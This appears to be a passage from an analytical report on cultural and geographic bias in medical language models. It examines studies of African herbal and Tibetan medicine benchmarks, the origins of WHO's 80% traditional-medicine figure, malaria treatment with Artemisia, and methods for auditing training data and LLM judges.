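Most of the patients in these experiments were invented. The researchers showed that models gave different, wrong or unsuitable answers, and inferred that acting on them might hurt someone. One exception is *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, which used real records from a hospital in Pakistan. Medical models did worse on these records than in settings in the Global North, which the paper attributes to training data from high-income countries. The study tested how well the models processed the notes, and did not report that they harmed patients.

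The treatment failures in French Guiana affected real patients, but the reports are about a drug, not a model's advice. Bui and colleagues found no research on whether people in non-Western health systems make better decisions when a model adapts to local practice or when it follows international guidelines.

The possible harm is easiest to see in Wong's experiment. In all 30 runs, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco who did not mention the city would have been told to make a doctor's appointment. If pressure was building inside their skull, they could lose their sight while waiting. But an English speaker with the same symptoms would usually have been told the same thing, and without a doctor's judgement of the case, it is impossible to say who received the worse advice.

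## How do models treat traditional medicine, and when is that treatment biased?

National guidelines differ, but most belong to biomedicine, the medicine taught in most medical schools and tested in clinical trials. Many patients also use traditional medicine, meaning health systems and remedies rooted in local or historical practice. Two research teams have tested how language models treat it, one using African herbal remedies and the other Tibetan medicine. Both reported that models favour medical systems from outside the tradition being tested, although this result is partly due to how the tests were designed.

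### WHO's position

The developers of GlobalHealthAtlas warned that the policy frameworks of international organizations may overlook traditional medicine, but WHO's recent publications do address it. On 26 May 2025 WHO's member states agreed on a ten-year strategy for "traditional, complementary and integrative medicine", according to WHO's *Traditional medicine takes centre stage* (2025). WHO's *Draft global traditional medicine strategy (2025–2034)* (2024) aims for universal access to such care where it is safe and effective. In the draft, WHO asks governments to include safe and effective treatments in their clinical guidelines and national lists of essential medicines, and commits to developing AI tools for traditional medicine.

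The condition can be read in several ways. The draft accepts evidence from both "research and practices" and recognizes the right of Indigenous Peoples to their traditional medicines. It also calls for strict regulation of products used for medical purposes and acknowledges that the field needs more data on safety and effectiveness. Devex's *WHO adopts new global strategy on traditional medicine* reported deep divisions among governments about how to balance cultural respect with scientific rigour. Governments that disagreed about how much proof a remedy needs could still vote for the same text.

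WHO has also included traditional medicine in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which health services use to code diagnoses. The chapter on traditional medicine is optional (WHO, *ICD-11 Fact Sheet*, 2026). Its original module covered only the Chinese system (Policy Circle, *ICD-11 Inclusion of Ayurveda, Siddha, Unani reclaims global health narrative*). In 2025 WHO added a module for Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani, three systems practised in India (Medical Dialogues, *WHO unveils 2025 update to 11th revision of International Classification of Diseases*). Neither module covers African herbal medicine or Tibetan medicine. A code lets a clinic record a traditional diagnosis but does not show that the matching treatment works.

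The third publication, *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine* (2025), is about AI itself. It is a joint brief by WHO and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and the World Intellectual Property Organization also took part. It warns that models trained on poor data about traditional medicine may make inaccurate statements, and that AI systems detached from these traditions may lead people to undervalue them. It also warns of biopiracy, the use of a community's knowledge for profit without its consent. India has digitized thousands of traditional formulations partly to prevent this, and shares them with patent offices under non-disclosure agreements. Some knowledge is missing from public text because its holders want to control who uses it.

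India's Ministry of Ayush, which oversees Ayurveda and several other traditional systems, paid for the brief. The brief's literature review included only open-access publications in English. As with WHO's disease guidelines, the traditions that receive attention probably depend partly on who is willing to fund the work. By 2018, 41 of the 47 countries in WHO's African Region had a national policy on traditional medicine, compared with 11 of 53 in the European Region, so the lack of an African module is not due to a lack of interest from African governments.

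None of these publications specifies which remedy a clinician should give for which illness. A model trained on them could produce supportive statements about traditional medicine in general but be unable to describe any remedy correctly.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

WHO documents have also spread a doubtful claim in favour of traditional medicine, that 80% of people in Africa, or in developing countries generally, rely on it. Africa Check's *80% of South Africans don’t consult traditional healers* traced the figure through a series of WHO publications to a chapter by Robert Bannerman, who had managed WHO's traditional medicine programme.

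| WHO publication | What it claims about the 80% |
|---|---|
| Bannerman's chapter, 1983 | Disadvantaged groups, served by healers, make up about 80% of the world's population and lack easy access to permanent health care |
| Strategy for the African Region, 2001–2010 | 80% of rural people in developing countries depend on traditional medicine |
| Global strategy, 2002–2005 | Up to 80% of people in Africa use it to help meet their health needs |
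| Fact sheet, 2008 | In some Asian and African countries, 80% of people depend on it for primary care |

Bannerman was describing how many people lacked easy access to health care. He did not report a survey of how many used traditional medicine, and he gave no data or reference for his number. Later authors presented the number as a measure of use, then changed which people it applied to.

Surveys give much lower figures for visits to healers. *Use of traditional medicine in middle-income countries* (Oyebode, Kandala and colleagues, 2016) analysed interviews with 35,334 adults from 2007 to 2010. In India, 19.0% had consulted a traditional practitioner in the previous year, compared with 9.4% in China, 1.5% in Ghana and 0.02% in South Africa.

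These figures leave out people who prepare herbs at home or buy them at a market, and that group could be large. *Use of traditional medicine for hypertension, diabetes and hypercholesterolaemia* (Sulola, Sibai and colleagues, 2025) found that, in surveys from 70 low- and middle-income countries and territories, only about half of the people who used traditional remedies for high blood pressure or diabetes had ever seen a healer about the condition. Even when the researchers counted use of the remedies themselves, the share was 14.7% among people with diagnosed diabetes and 8.1% among those with diagnosed high blood pressure. For high blood pressure, it ranged from 1.0% in Kenya to 45.4% in Paraguay.

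Broader definitions of traditional medicine give higher estimates of its use. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on a review of 180 studies that found relatively high use in sub-Saharan Africa, including for malaria, cancer and pregnancy. *Prevalence of herbal and traditional medicine in Ethiopia* pooled 20 years of studies and estimated that 65% of Ethiopians used traditional medicine and 46% used herbs. It still concluded that the usual 80% figure was too high. Use depends so much on the country, the illness and the survey question that no single percentage can describe the whole continent.

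The old 80% figure is still cited. Devex opened its 2025 report by saying that more than 80% of the world's population relies on traditional medicine. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites two recent papers for its figure that roughly 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. WHO officials now also use a different statistic. According to *Healing the future*, the acting director of WHO's traditional medicine centre said in 2026 that 90% of countries report that 40–90% of their populations use traditional medicine.

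People repeated the 80% figure until its origin and meaning were lost, and a model trained on WHO's archive might do the same. The figure appears there in several documents that look like separate sources but all go back to one unsupported sentence. In this case, the error would make traditional medicine seem more important than it is.

### Four tasks with different standards

Suppose a woman in Uganda takes diabetes tablets and a herbal remedy, and asks a chatbot about her treatment. A good answer may involve up to four tasks.

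| Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Describe | Explain correctly what the remedy is and how people use it |
| Acknowledge | Take into account that she uses it, without mocking or ignoring her |
| Warn | Mention known interactions with her tablets, or admit that nobody has studied the combination |
| Recommend | Advise her to take it, if the evidence supports that |

A model needs good sources from within a tradition to describe it correctly. Clinical trials have little bearing on whether Tibetan medicine attributes an illness to a particular humour. But recommending a remedy requires reasons to think it works and is safe, so a model can accurately describe a remedy and advise against it in the same answer.

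Traditional remedies can interact with prescribed medicine. Going by Sulola and colleagues' figures, about 11.5% of people with diagnosed diabetes were combining the two, while 3.2% used traditional remedies alone. If a herb and the prescribed tablets both lower blood sugar, together they could lower it too far. A model's advice about an ordinary prescription could therefore be dangerous if its questions to the patient don't cover herbs.

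The Tibetan study mainly tests description, while the African one mixes description with recommendation, which makes its results harder to interpret. Neither tests whether models acknowledge a patient's remedies or warn about interactions.

### African herbal remedies

Nimo and colleagues collected more than 130 country-remedy pairs, covering over 100 remedies from ten African countries. They searched PubMed for English-language papers published between 2020 and 2024, which left out research in French and Portuguese. They kept a remedy only if it met WHO guidelines on traditional medicine and published studies reported results and safety comparable to those of an established biomedical treatment.

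WHO guidelines therefore helped to shape the test, but they cannot show that the remedies work. The guidelines that Nimo and colleagues cite cover topics such as growing medicinal plants and running laboratory studies and clinical trials. A researcher can follow them perfectly and still find that a plant has no effect. The team's screening form required a study to meet a minimum standard of evidence, but toxicity data and a control group were optional. It would be remarkable if more than 100 herbs matched established treatments, and the paper does not set out the evidence for each one.

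The researchers then tested five medical models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all much less capable than the best current systems. Each multiple-choice question offered two herbs and two drugs. In one example, a 25-year-old man in Cameroon has malaria, and the options are dwarf palm, chloroquine, metformin and *Spilanthes oleracea*, which is keyed as correct. Metformin is a diabetes drug, and chloroquine represents biomedicine poorly here because the most dangerous malaria parasite is widely resistant to it. The options include none of the combination drugs that WHO recommends.

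The full question also asks which "commonly used traditional medicinal herbal plant" is most appropriate. A model that used only this phrase would rule out both drugs and guess between the two herbs, scoring about 50%. In another version, the researchers removed the patient description and the question, leaving only the four options and an instruction to choose the most appropriate answer.

| Model | Chose either herb, options only | Chose the keyed herb, full question | Chose the other herb, full question | Keyed herb as a share of herb choices |
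|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 52.2% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 53.8% | 47.9% | 37.1% | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 78.5% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 57% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 55.9% | 47.9% | 37.1% | 56% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 48.9% | 52.4% | 37.8% | 58% |

BioMistral-7B almost always chose a herb when asked for one, but it picked the herb marked correct in the answer key no more often than a coin toss would. The other models did slightly better. Their scores are good evidence that they could follow the instruction, but weak evidence that they knew African herbal medicine. Two of the models have identical results for the full question, possibly because of a copying error.

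OpenBioLLM-70B chose a herb about 79% of the time when given only the answer options. Nimo and colleagues call this a strong traditional bias, but the prompt included no patient or illness, and the model split its choices almost evenly between the two herbs. It may have favored them because plant names are unusual in a medical test and so looked like the focus of the question. Still, the result does not fit the view that medical models always prefer drugs.

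A third version added false cultural notes to the options, such as a claim that chloroquine was an old European folk medicine. Every model chose the herb marked correct in the answer key more often. Nimo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that superficial cues swayed the models. However, their printed example also includes an instruction to choose "the aligned traditional remedy". This second request for a herb could explain much of the increase.

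#### The two bias scores

For a more direct comparison, the researchers gave three of the smaller models a sentence to complete, with one herb and one drug as possible endings. They calculated the Cultural Bias Score (CBS), which an earlier team had developed, as follows:

CBS = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[log P(b | x) ≥ log P(a | x)]

D is the set of prompts, x is one prompt, a is the herb and b is the drug. P is the probability that the model assigns to an ending, calculated by averaging the log probabilities of the ending's tokens. The bracket is 1 if the drug is at least as probable as the herb and 0 otherwise. If the drug is at least as probable in 8 of 10 prompts, the score is 0.8, regardless of the size of the differences in probability.

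Without examples in the prompt (a "zero-shot" test), BioMistral-7B scored about 0.73 and the other two about 0.80. This is the study's best evidence of a preference for biomedicine. Part of the preference may come from vocabulary, because "chloroquine" probably appears far more often in the training data than the Latin name of an African plant. The three models had been close to evenly balanced when the prompt contained only the multiple-choice options, so the preference depends on how the researchers ask.

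Nimo and colleagues' second measure, Cultural Bias Attribution (CBA), concerns the effect of cultural details in the prompt. It uses a technique called integrated gradients. The researchers start with a version of the prompt without the cultural details and move in small steps towards the full prompt. At each step, they measure how a slight change to each token's numerical representation would affect the log-probability of an ending. Adding up these effects gives a total, IG, for each ending, and the score is:

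CBA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[IG(x, b) ≥ IG(x, a)]

When calculated exactly, IG equals the change in the ending's log-probability between the two versions of the prompt. An invented example shows how the two scores can differ.

| | Herb | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability without cultural details | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Log-probability with cultural details | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| Change (IG) | +2.0 | +0.2 |

The drug is still more probable, so this prompt counts as 1 towards the CBS. The cultural details helped the herb more than the drug, so it counts as 0 towards the CBA. A high CBA therefore means that cultural details usually favour the drug. Yet Nimo and colleagues interpret a high CBA combined with a lower CBS as a sign that prompts are moving a model towards local remedies. This interpretation seems to conflict with their own formula, so the CBS results are safer to use.

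Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered the CBS by roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Instructions that gave the model a role lowered BioMistral-7B's score to about 0.63 but shifted UltraMedical-8B further towards drugs. Developers therefore cannot assume that an instruction to respect local practice will work the same way in every model.

### Tibetan medicine

Tibetan medicine explains illness as an imbalance between three humours, *rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*. A practitioner judges the imbalance from the patient's complaints, tongue, urine and pulse, then treats it with diet, changes in behaviour, medicines and external therapies. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,719 test items in Tibetan about 467 diseases, written using the *Four Tantras*, the tradition's foundational text. Of these, 3,289 are multiple-choice questions, each with four types of answer.

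| Type of answer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Faithful answer | The correct answer in Tibetan medicine |
| Tibetan distractor | Tibetan concepts applied wrongly |
| Chinese medicine distractor | An answer that fits traditional Chinese medicine |
| Biomedical distractor | An answer that fits biomedicine |

For the last two types, a Tibetan medicine expert described each case in Chinese without Tibetan medical terms. Three licensed doctors of Chinese medicine and three biomedical physicians then gave the answers they considered most likely in their own systems. A "biomedical error" in this test can therefore be what a licensed physician would advise for the patient. It is wrong as an account of Tibetan medicine, but the score does not measure which treatment works better.

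The researchers asked the models for "the most appropriate answer" without naming a tradition, although the Tibetan wording and medical terms make the intended one fairly clear. They tested six large models, first without an example and then with one.

| Model | Average accuracy, no example | Average accuracy, one example | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.55% | 64.27% | Nearly even |
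| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.89% | 65.90% | Chinese medicine |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.10% | 65.47% | Biomedicine |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.11% | 57.47% | Chinese medicine |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.50% | 43.98% | Chinese medicine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.61% | 45.22% | Biomedicine |

All six models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing on questions about Tibetan medicine, but none did well overall. They did best on lifestyle advice, where GPT-5.4 reached 91% without an example in the prompt. General medical knowledge probably helps there, since different medical systems may agree that a patient should rest. The best score on basic concepts was 52%.

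The models did worse when they had to write answers. GPT-5.4, the judge, gave most of them 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1 for their Tibetan, but their scores for accuracy, completeness and other aspects of content were mostly between 0.20 and 0.50. A patient who judged these answers by their fluency would trust them too much. Claude's Tibetan was weaker, so some of its mistakes may come from trouble with the language rather than a preference for another medical system.

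#### Measuring the drift

Zhang and colleagues used two formulas to analyse the wrong answers. Ontology Drift Log-Odds (ODLO) compares answers from outside systems with mistakes inside Tibetan medicine. Biomedical–TCM Drift Log-Odds (BTD-LO) compares the two outside systems, where TCM stands for traditional Chinese medicine:

ODLO = ln[(N_TCM + N_bio + 0.5) / (N_Tib + 0.5)]

BTD-LO = ln[(N_bio + 0.5) / (N_TCM + 0.5)]

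Each N is the number of times the model chose that type of wrong answer, and the 0.5 prevents division by zero. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes, choosing 18 biomedical answers, 12 from Chinese medicine and 10 wrong Tibetan ones. Its ODLO is ln(30.5/10.5), or about 1.07, and its BTD-LO is ln(18.5/12.5), or about 0.39. The positive BTD-LO means the outside answers lean towards biomedicine.

A positive ODLO does not prove that a model drifts towards outside systems, although Zhang and colleagues treat any score above zero as drift. Two of the three wrong options come from outside systems, so a model that chose among the wrong options at random would pick an outside answer two-thirds of the time, for an ODLO of about ln 2, or 0.69. Every model scored above 0.48, but a score of 0.48 would mean that 62% of the mistakes were outside answers, a smaller share than random choice would produce.

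Claude had the highest score, 0.91, which means about 71% of its mistakes were outside answers. With around 1,900 mistakes, the difference from 67% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than comparing the score with zero would suggest.

BTD-LO has no such problem, because there is one distractor from each outside system and random choice gives a score of zero. Claude scored +0.17, so about 54% of its outside answers were biomedical. GLM-4.7 scored −0.52, so about 63% of its outside answers came from Chinese medicine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in training data explain part of this pattern. They also note that Tibetan and Chinese medicine share vocabulary, which may be why Google's Gemini leaned towards Chinese medicine as well. Models therefore do not always default to Western medicine, and one that replaces Tibetan medicine with Chinese medicine may be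 just as unhelpful to a Tibetan practitioner as one that replaces it with biomedicine.

#### When the model had already given the right answer

A follow-up test provides stronger evidence of a preference. Zhang and colleagues took treatment questions that a model had answered correctly and that experts agreed had comparable treatments in all three systems. They then gave the model three options, each correct in its own system. Four models kept the Tibetan answer 72–85% of the time, compared with about 58% for Claude and about 50% for DeepSeek.

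Zhang and colleagues' expectation of nearly 100% is too strict, because some of the original correct answers must have been lucky guesses. As a rough estimate, suppose Claude answered some questions reliably and picked at random from the four options for the rest. At its overall accuracy of 41%, about half of its correct answers would be random picks. If it picked again on those questions, it would keep the Tibetan answer about 67% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for DeepSeek. Both models fell below these estimates, so guessing alone probably doesn't explain their results.

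Finally, the researchers replaced the option from each model's favoured outside system with one that was clinically wrong even in that system. Most models rarely chose it, but DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese medicine answer 40.5% of the time and the correct Tibetan answer 24.0%. Choosing the wrong answer is a more serious failure than choosing a sound treatment from another tradition, because no tradition in the test supports it.

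### The missing link to WHO documents

Neither study isolates the effect of WHO documents on a model. Nimo and colleagues used WHO guidelines to choose the remedies, not to train the models, and did not compare versions of a model with and without WHO text. BioMistral's developers had trained it further on biomedical papers, which are at least as likely as WHO documents to be the source of its preference for drugs. Zhang and colleagues did not vary any training data either.

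The African study shows how WHO's standards can affect a measurement of bias. The researchers left out remedies that lacked the documentation the guidelines require, so a model lost no points for having no information about them. Healers who pass on their knowledge by word of mouth are the least likely to have such documentation.

### Is it biased to default to biomedicine?

The argument that it is biased can be set out in four steps.

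1. When a traditional and a biomedical treatment are both available, models tend to favour the biomedical one.
2. They do so because biomedicine dominates their training text, not because they have compared the treatments.
3. In some cases, the traditional treatment is as safe and effective as the biomedical one.
4. To favour one of two equally good treatments because more people have written about it is a bias.

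The default is therefore biased when the treatments are equally good. This conclusion does not extend to other cases, and most of the disagreement is about how often the treatments are equally good.

The evidence for a biomedical default is mixed. Three small models showed it when completing sentences, but a larger model chose herbs more often when it saw only the options, and half of the models in the Tibetan test leaned towards Chinese medicine. Both teams' claim about training text is plausible, but neither tested it. A model could also favour a drug because its training text included trials in which the drug worked, which would be a good reason to favour it.

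Findings of bias depend mainly on the assumption that the treatments being compared are equally good. Nimo and colleagues assumed this in their test but acknowledged in their limitations that it "may not hold in every scenario". When it doesn't hold, their score counts a model as biased for preferring the better treatment. Zhang and colleagues were more careful and had experts confirm that the treatments in their follow-up test were comparable, but expert agreement is still weaker evidence than a trial.

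Critics of the argument can point out that the evidence for drugs and herbs is seldom equal. A licensed drug has usually gone through trials that measured its dose, benefits and side effects, whereas researchers may have only studied a herb in a laboratory or asked people how they use it. Suppose a drug cures 95% of patients, and the best guess about a herb is that it is equally likely to cure 95% or 45%. The herb's expected cure rate is 70%, so even a doctor who respects the tradition should recommend the drug. The difference might matter less than cost or personal preference for a mild rash, but it would be decisive for an infection that can kill within days.

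Defenders of traditional medicine reply that trials are lacking partly because of who has had money for research, which connects this dispute to the charge of epistemic injustice. They have a point, and when no good trial exists, it is fairer for a model to say that a treatment has not been properly tested than that it does not work. A model should also apply the same standard to biomedicine, where WHO has often made strong recommendations on evidence rated low or very low under the GRADE system. But past unfairness in research funding does not show whether a herb works, so the missing trials still need to be run, as WHO's draft strategy proposes.

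Trying too hard to be culturally appropriate is also risky. Nimo and colleagues use nationality as a proxy for culture but acknowledge that practices differ within countries, for example between Yoruba and Hausa communities in Nigeria. A model that recommended herbs to Nigerians and drugs to Norwegians with the same illness would be giving people different care because of where they live, without asking what they want. Oyebode and colleagues found that most people in their surveys were using modern medicine, so a model that assumed an African patient would prefer a herb would often be wrong.

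The case for calling a model biased is much stronger when it only has to describe a tradition. No trial can justify presenting a Chinese diagnosis as a Tibetan one. Ignoring a herb a patient mentions is equally hard to defend, since even a doctor who thinks it useless needs to know that the patient is taking it. WHO's draft strategy includes a right to make informed choices about health, which require an accurate description of the remedy and an honest account of the evidence.

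### Malaria

Malaria is a hard case because many people treat it with herbs and it can kill. Nimo and colleagues open their paper with two possible chatbot responses to a question about malaria treatment in Nigeria. The "culturally adapted" response mentions bitter leaf (*Vernonia amygdalina*), a widely used remedy. The researchers call the other response, which doesn't mention it, medically accurate but lacking in local context. They also list bitter leaf as a treatment for fever and malaria in Uganda, but they describe no trial in which it cured malaria.

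The artemisinin-based combinations that WHO recommends for falciparum malaria were developed from traditional medicine. Artemisinin comes from *Artemisia annua*, a plant used for centuries in Chinese medicine, according to Inserm, France's national institute for medical research. Quinine, an older malaria drug, comes from the bark of the cinchona tree, which people in South America used against the disease long before chemists isolated the compound in 1820. WHO (2019) describes this history in a paper for its malaria advisers.

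WHO's *The use of non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia* (2019) states that, after a review of the evidence, WHO does not support using the plant material in any form to prevent or treat malaria. This includes tea, which might seem a reasonable option where the drugs are expensive. WHO's reasons include the difficulty of standardizing how people grow and prepare the plant, uncertain doses, and a lack of evidence that the products are safe and effective. One cup of tea may contain much less of the active ingredient than another without the patient being able to tell.

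Inserm describes a debate in which some scientists see a role for *Artemisia* products in remote areas where malaria is common, while most researchers point to the lack of solid data. *Imported Plasmodium falciparum malaria following non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia annua prophylaxis* (Argemi, Houze and colleagues, 2019) reports malaria after the use of *Artemisia* for prevention. Such a report shows that the plant can fail to prevent malaria, but it cannot establish how often this happens.

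WHO's statement does not cover bitter leaf, but its reasoning applies. If the evidence is too weak to support using a plant that contains a proven malaria drug, a model has even less reason to recommend bitter leaf in place of treatment. A good answer to a Nigerian patient with a fever could say that many people use bitter leaf, ask whether the patient has taken any, and explain that it should not delay a malaria test or replace a recommended drug. If the patient wanted to take it as well, the model should check for interactions and say what is unknown. Leaving bitter leaf out of a short answer would be a minor omission compared with recommending it as a cure.

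A model that repeated WHO's position on *Artemisia*, with its source and date, would be giving sound advice. But a system that retrieved only one of the relevant WHO documents could mislead users. If it found only the 2025 strategy, it might say that WHO supports traditional medicine and imply that this includes herbal tea for malaria. It might also say that WHO opposes herbal remedies in general if it found only the *Artemisia* statement. Both documents are consistent with a policy of supporting treatments that have good evidence.

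WHO acknowledges that in some countries the recommended drugs are available only at high prices or are of poor quality. A patient there may have no alternative to a herb, or only a fake tablet. Telling such a patient that herbs are unproven is correct but not much help. The model's answer should also include where to get a test and a reliable drug, which requires local information that is in neither WHO's statement nor a list of traditional remedies.

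## How can the skew be audited?

An audit that traced WHO's text from the archive through training to a model's answers would have three stages, each producing a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | What the auditor examines | What the results can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The texts a developer collected | Representational skew | Whether a model learned it |
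| Procedure | The prompts, filters and judges a developer used | A step that favours one body's positions | How much that step changed the finished model |
| Answers | A model's replies to matched questions about different places | Normative or geographic bias | Which training text caused the bias |

When companies keep their training data secret, outsiders can audit only the last stage. GlobalHealthAtlas is easier to audit because Yan and colleagues published their prompts and released the judge and the trained model.

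### Counting the documents

For each document, an auditor records the region it concerns, the region whose institutions wrote it, and its language, date, topic and issuing body. Simply counting documents by origin can reveal a skew. In the benchmark that Tan and colleagues built, 63% of the guidelines came from Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, which have under 3% of the world's population. Combining categories can reveal gaps in a region's coverage. For example, 450 of a region's 500 documents might be about HIV, or newer editions might have replaced most of the 500.

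The measured skew also depends on whether the auditor counts documents, tokens or passages. WHO supplied about 0.5% of the documents in Meditron's guideline collection but 5% of the tokens, because its guidelines are much longer than the average WikiDoc page. Token counts better reflect what a model was trained on. For a retrieval system, which searches passages, the auditor should count passages.

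Developers also discard a lot of what they collect. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe et al., 2025) describes HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens that keeps only English texts whose licences allow commercial use. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of the corpus. Either rule could remove more of one region's documents than another's, so the auditor should count each region's documents before and after each filter.

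Documents are hard to count by their authors' country. Bui and colleagues assigned a PubMed article to a country only if all its authors worked at institutions there. Under that rule, a malaria trial by nine researchers in Uganda and one in Britain counts for neither country, so the rule would undercount countries whose researchers often work with foreign partners. WHO itself published most of the documents in its archive, so an auditor would have to decide whether a report from WHO's African office counts as African.

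### The coverage ratio

To judge whether a region's share of the documents is low, the auditor needs something to compare it with. One option is a coverage ratio:

Coverage ratio = share of documents ÷ share of disease burden

The skew can be audited with a ratio that compares a region's share of the archive with its share of the world's disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A ratio of 1 means that the two shares match. If a region carries a quarter of the world's burden, for example, a ratio of 1 would mean that it also accounts for a quarter of a hypothetical archive.

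| | Share of documents | Share of burden | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the region | 18% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Written by the region's institutions | 4% | 25% | 0.16 |

The region is moderately under-represented as a subject, but its institutions wrote only about a sixth of the share of documents that its disease burden would suggest. Outsiders wrote at least 14 of every 18 documents about the region, even assuming that its own institutions wrote about nowhere else.

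Researchers already use a similar measure for clinical trials. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* divides a group's share of trial participants by its share of patients, and treats a result below 0.8 as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation. Both hypothetical ratios fall below 0.8. But these cutoffs are conventions, and nobody has shown that a model's answers get worse when a region's ratio drops below 0.8.

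The lower figure is realistic. Gavi's *The bias in medical research* describes a study of 2,472 randomized trials published in leading medical journals between 2019 and 2024. Only 3.9% of the trials took place exclusively in Africa, which has roughly 25% of the world's disease burden, according to Semafor's *Clinical trials are neglecting Africa, study finds*. These figures also give a ratio of 0.16, although the 3.9% excludes trials that ran both in Africa and elsewhere. *Overcoming Vaccine Inequities and Research Gaps in Africa* puts the continent's share of trials before the COVID-19 pandemic at 2% and its share of the burden at more than 20%, for a ratio below 0.1.

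The burden figures may also be wrong. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* cautions that prevalence estimates partly reflect who gets a diagnosis and who can reach a doctor. If a region's clinics miss many cases, its recorded burden will be too low and its coverage ratio too high. The worst-served regions could therefore look better covered than they are.

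A ratio of 1 isn't always the right target, because a good global guideline can serve many countries. The auditor should report documents that concern no particular region as a separate category instead of dividing them among regions.

### Does a model repeat the skew in its text?

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested this link for US demographic groups in *Cross-Care* (2024). They counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and ranked the groups for each disease. They then produced a second ranking from two families of models trained only on The Pile, Pythia and Mamba, by measuring the probability that each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They compared both rankings with official US prevalence figures, which were available in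 usable form for only 15 of the diseases.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of groups at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. If two rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, tau is 0.4. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and a score near 0 means no relationship.

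The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence (tau of about zero). They usually matched The Pile better, especially on gender, but still not very well. In The Pile, white people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, and Indigenous people were second from bottom for 86. The models ranked either Black or white people first for most diseases and nearly always ranked Hispanic people second from bottom. Larger models generally followed The Pile's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones. Models also did no better on diseases mentioned often in The Pile.

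If the same holds for regions, the number of WHO documents about Africa would only loosely predict a model's output about Africa. Chen and colleagues also tested Meditron, whose extra medical training included WHO guidelines. That training changed the model's rankings of the groups but did not bring them closer to real prevalence.

The counts are rough because the software could not distinguish "white" as a racial term from "white blood cells". The sentences also test associations, not medical advice, and a model that associates a disease with the wrong group might still give correct advice about a patient.

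Later studies also found that models represent real populations poorly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models have learned how characteristics such as disease risk are distributed, and found that they have not. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models, which did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population. All four models relied heavily on demographic details but applied them differently.

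Maslenkova and colleagues came closer to showing cause by changing the training text. They trained nine models, three kinds on each of HC4 and two general web collections, using 89 billion tokens per model. They compared the tone of the models' writing about different groups with Wikipedia's. Models trained on HC4 tended to write more neutrally about ethnic groups, while those trained on one of the web collections tended to write more positively. The training text is the most likely reason for this difference, although each collection also had its own tokenizer. The experiment did not compare world regions or isolate WHO's documents, but the same design could do both.

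### Testing the procedure and the judge

An auditor can follow a few hundred passages through the training procedure and record whether each one passes the quality filter and whether the finished item still names the institution and the date. If passages from some regions fail the filter more often, local experts should check the rejected items, because some may have failed for good reasons.

Auditing a judge requires a different test, built from pairs of answers. One answer in each pair follows WHO and the other follows a local guideline. A panel that includes local clinicians has agreed that both have equal support. For an Indian adult with a BMI of 26, for example, one answer would say "overweight" under WHO's international standard and the other would say "obese" under the Indian consensus. The two answers should match in length, tone and detail, so that only the position differs. The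 judge then scores each answer separately, several times.

Because Yan and colleagues' judge is given an answer key, the auditor should run every pair twice, once with each answer as the key. If the judge only follows the key, its preference will reverse by the same margin when the key changes. Suppose the WHO answer leads by 4 points when it is the key but trails by only 2 when the Indian answer is. The judge then favours the WHO answer by an average of 1 point across the two runs.

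In a further round, the auditor changes only the name attached to each answer. If the score rises when "an Indian expert group" is replaced with "WHO", the judge is giving credit for the name. The auditor should also include pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong, because otherwise a judge that gave every answer a 7 would look fair.

Yan and colleagues checked whether their judge was too harsh on ordinary medical answers by comparing its scores with GPT-5's on 100 answers to MedQA questions. The average reasoning scores were almost the same, at 8.12 and 8.18. But the comparison covered reasoning and terminology, not the Consensus Alignment score, where a preference for WHO would be most likely to appear. MedQA's American exam questions would also be poorly suited to detecting that preference.

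The Japanese version of HealthBench gives a clearer example of a judge penalizing local advice. In one scenario from *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 advised a person with diabetes to eat protein such as fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The judge failed the answer on one criterion, partly because it did not mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Another criterion was about unsupervised use of a strong steroid that patients in Japan can get only on prescription.

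Hisada and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the scenarios and scoring criteria by whether they suited Japan. It labelled 82% of the scenarios directly applicable, but only 39% of the criteria. The 39% may understate how many criteria suit Japan. The counts for the criteria add up to 5,000, the number of scenarios, which suggests that the model labelled each scenario's list of criteria as a whole. If so, one unsuitable criterion could have kept an entire list from being labelled directly applicable. No Japanese doctor checked the labels.

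### Swapping the place and the source

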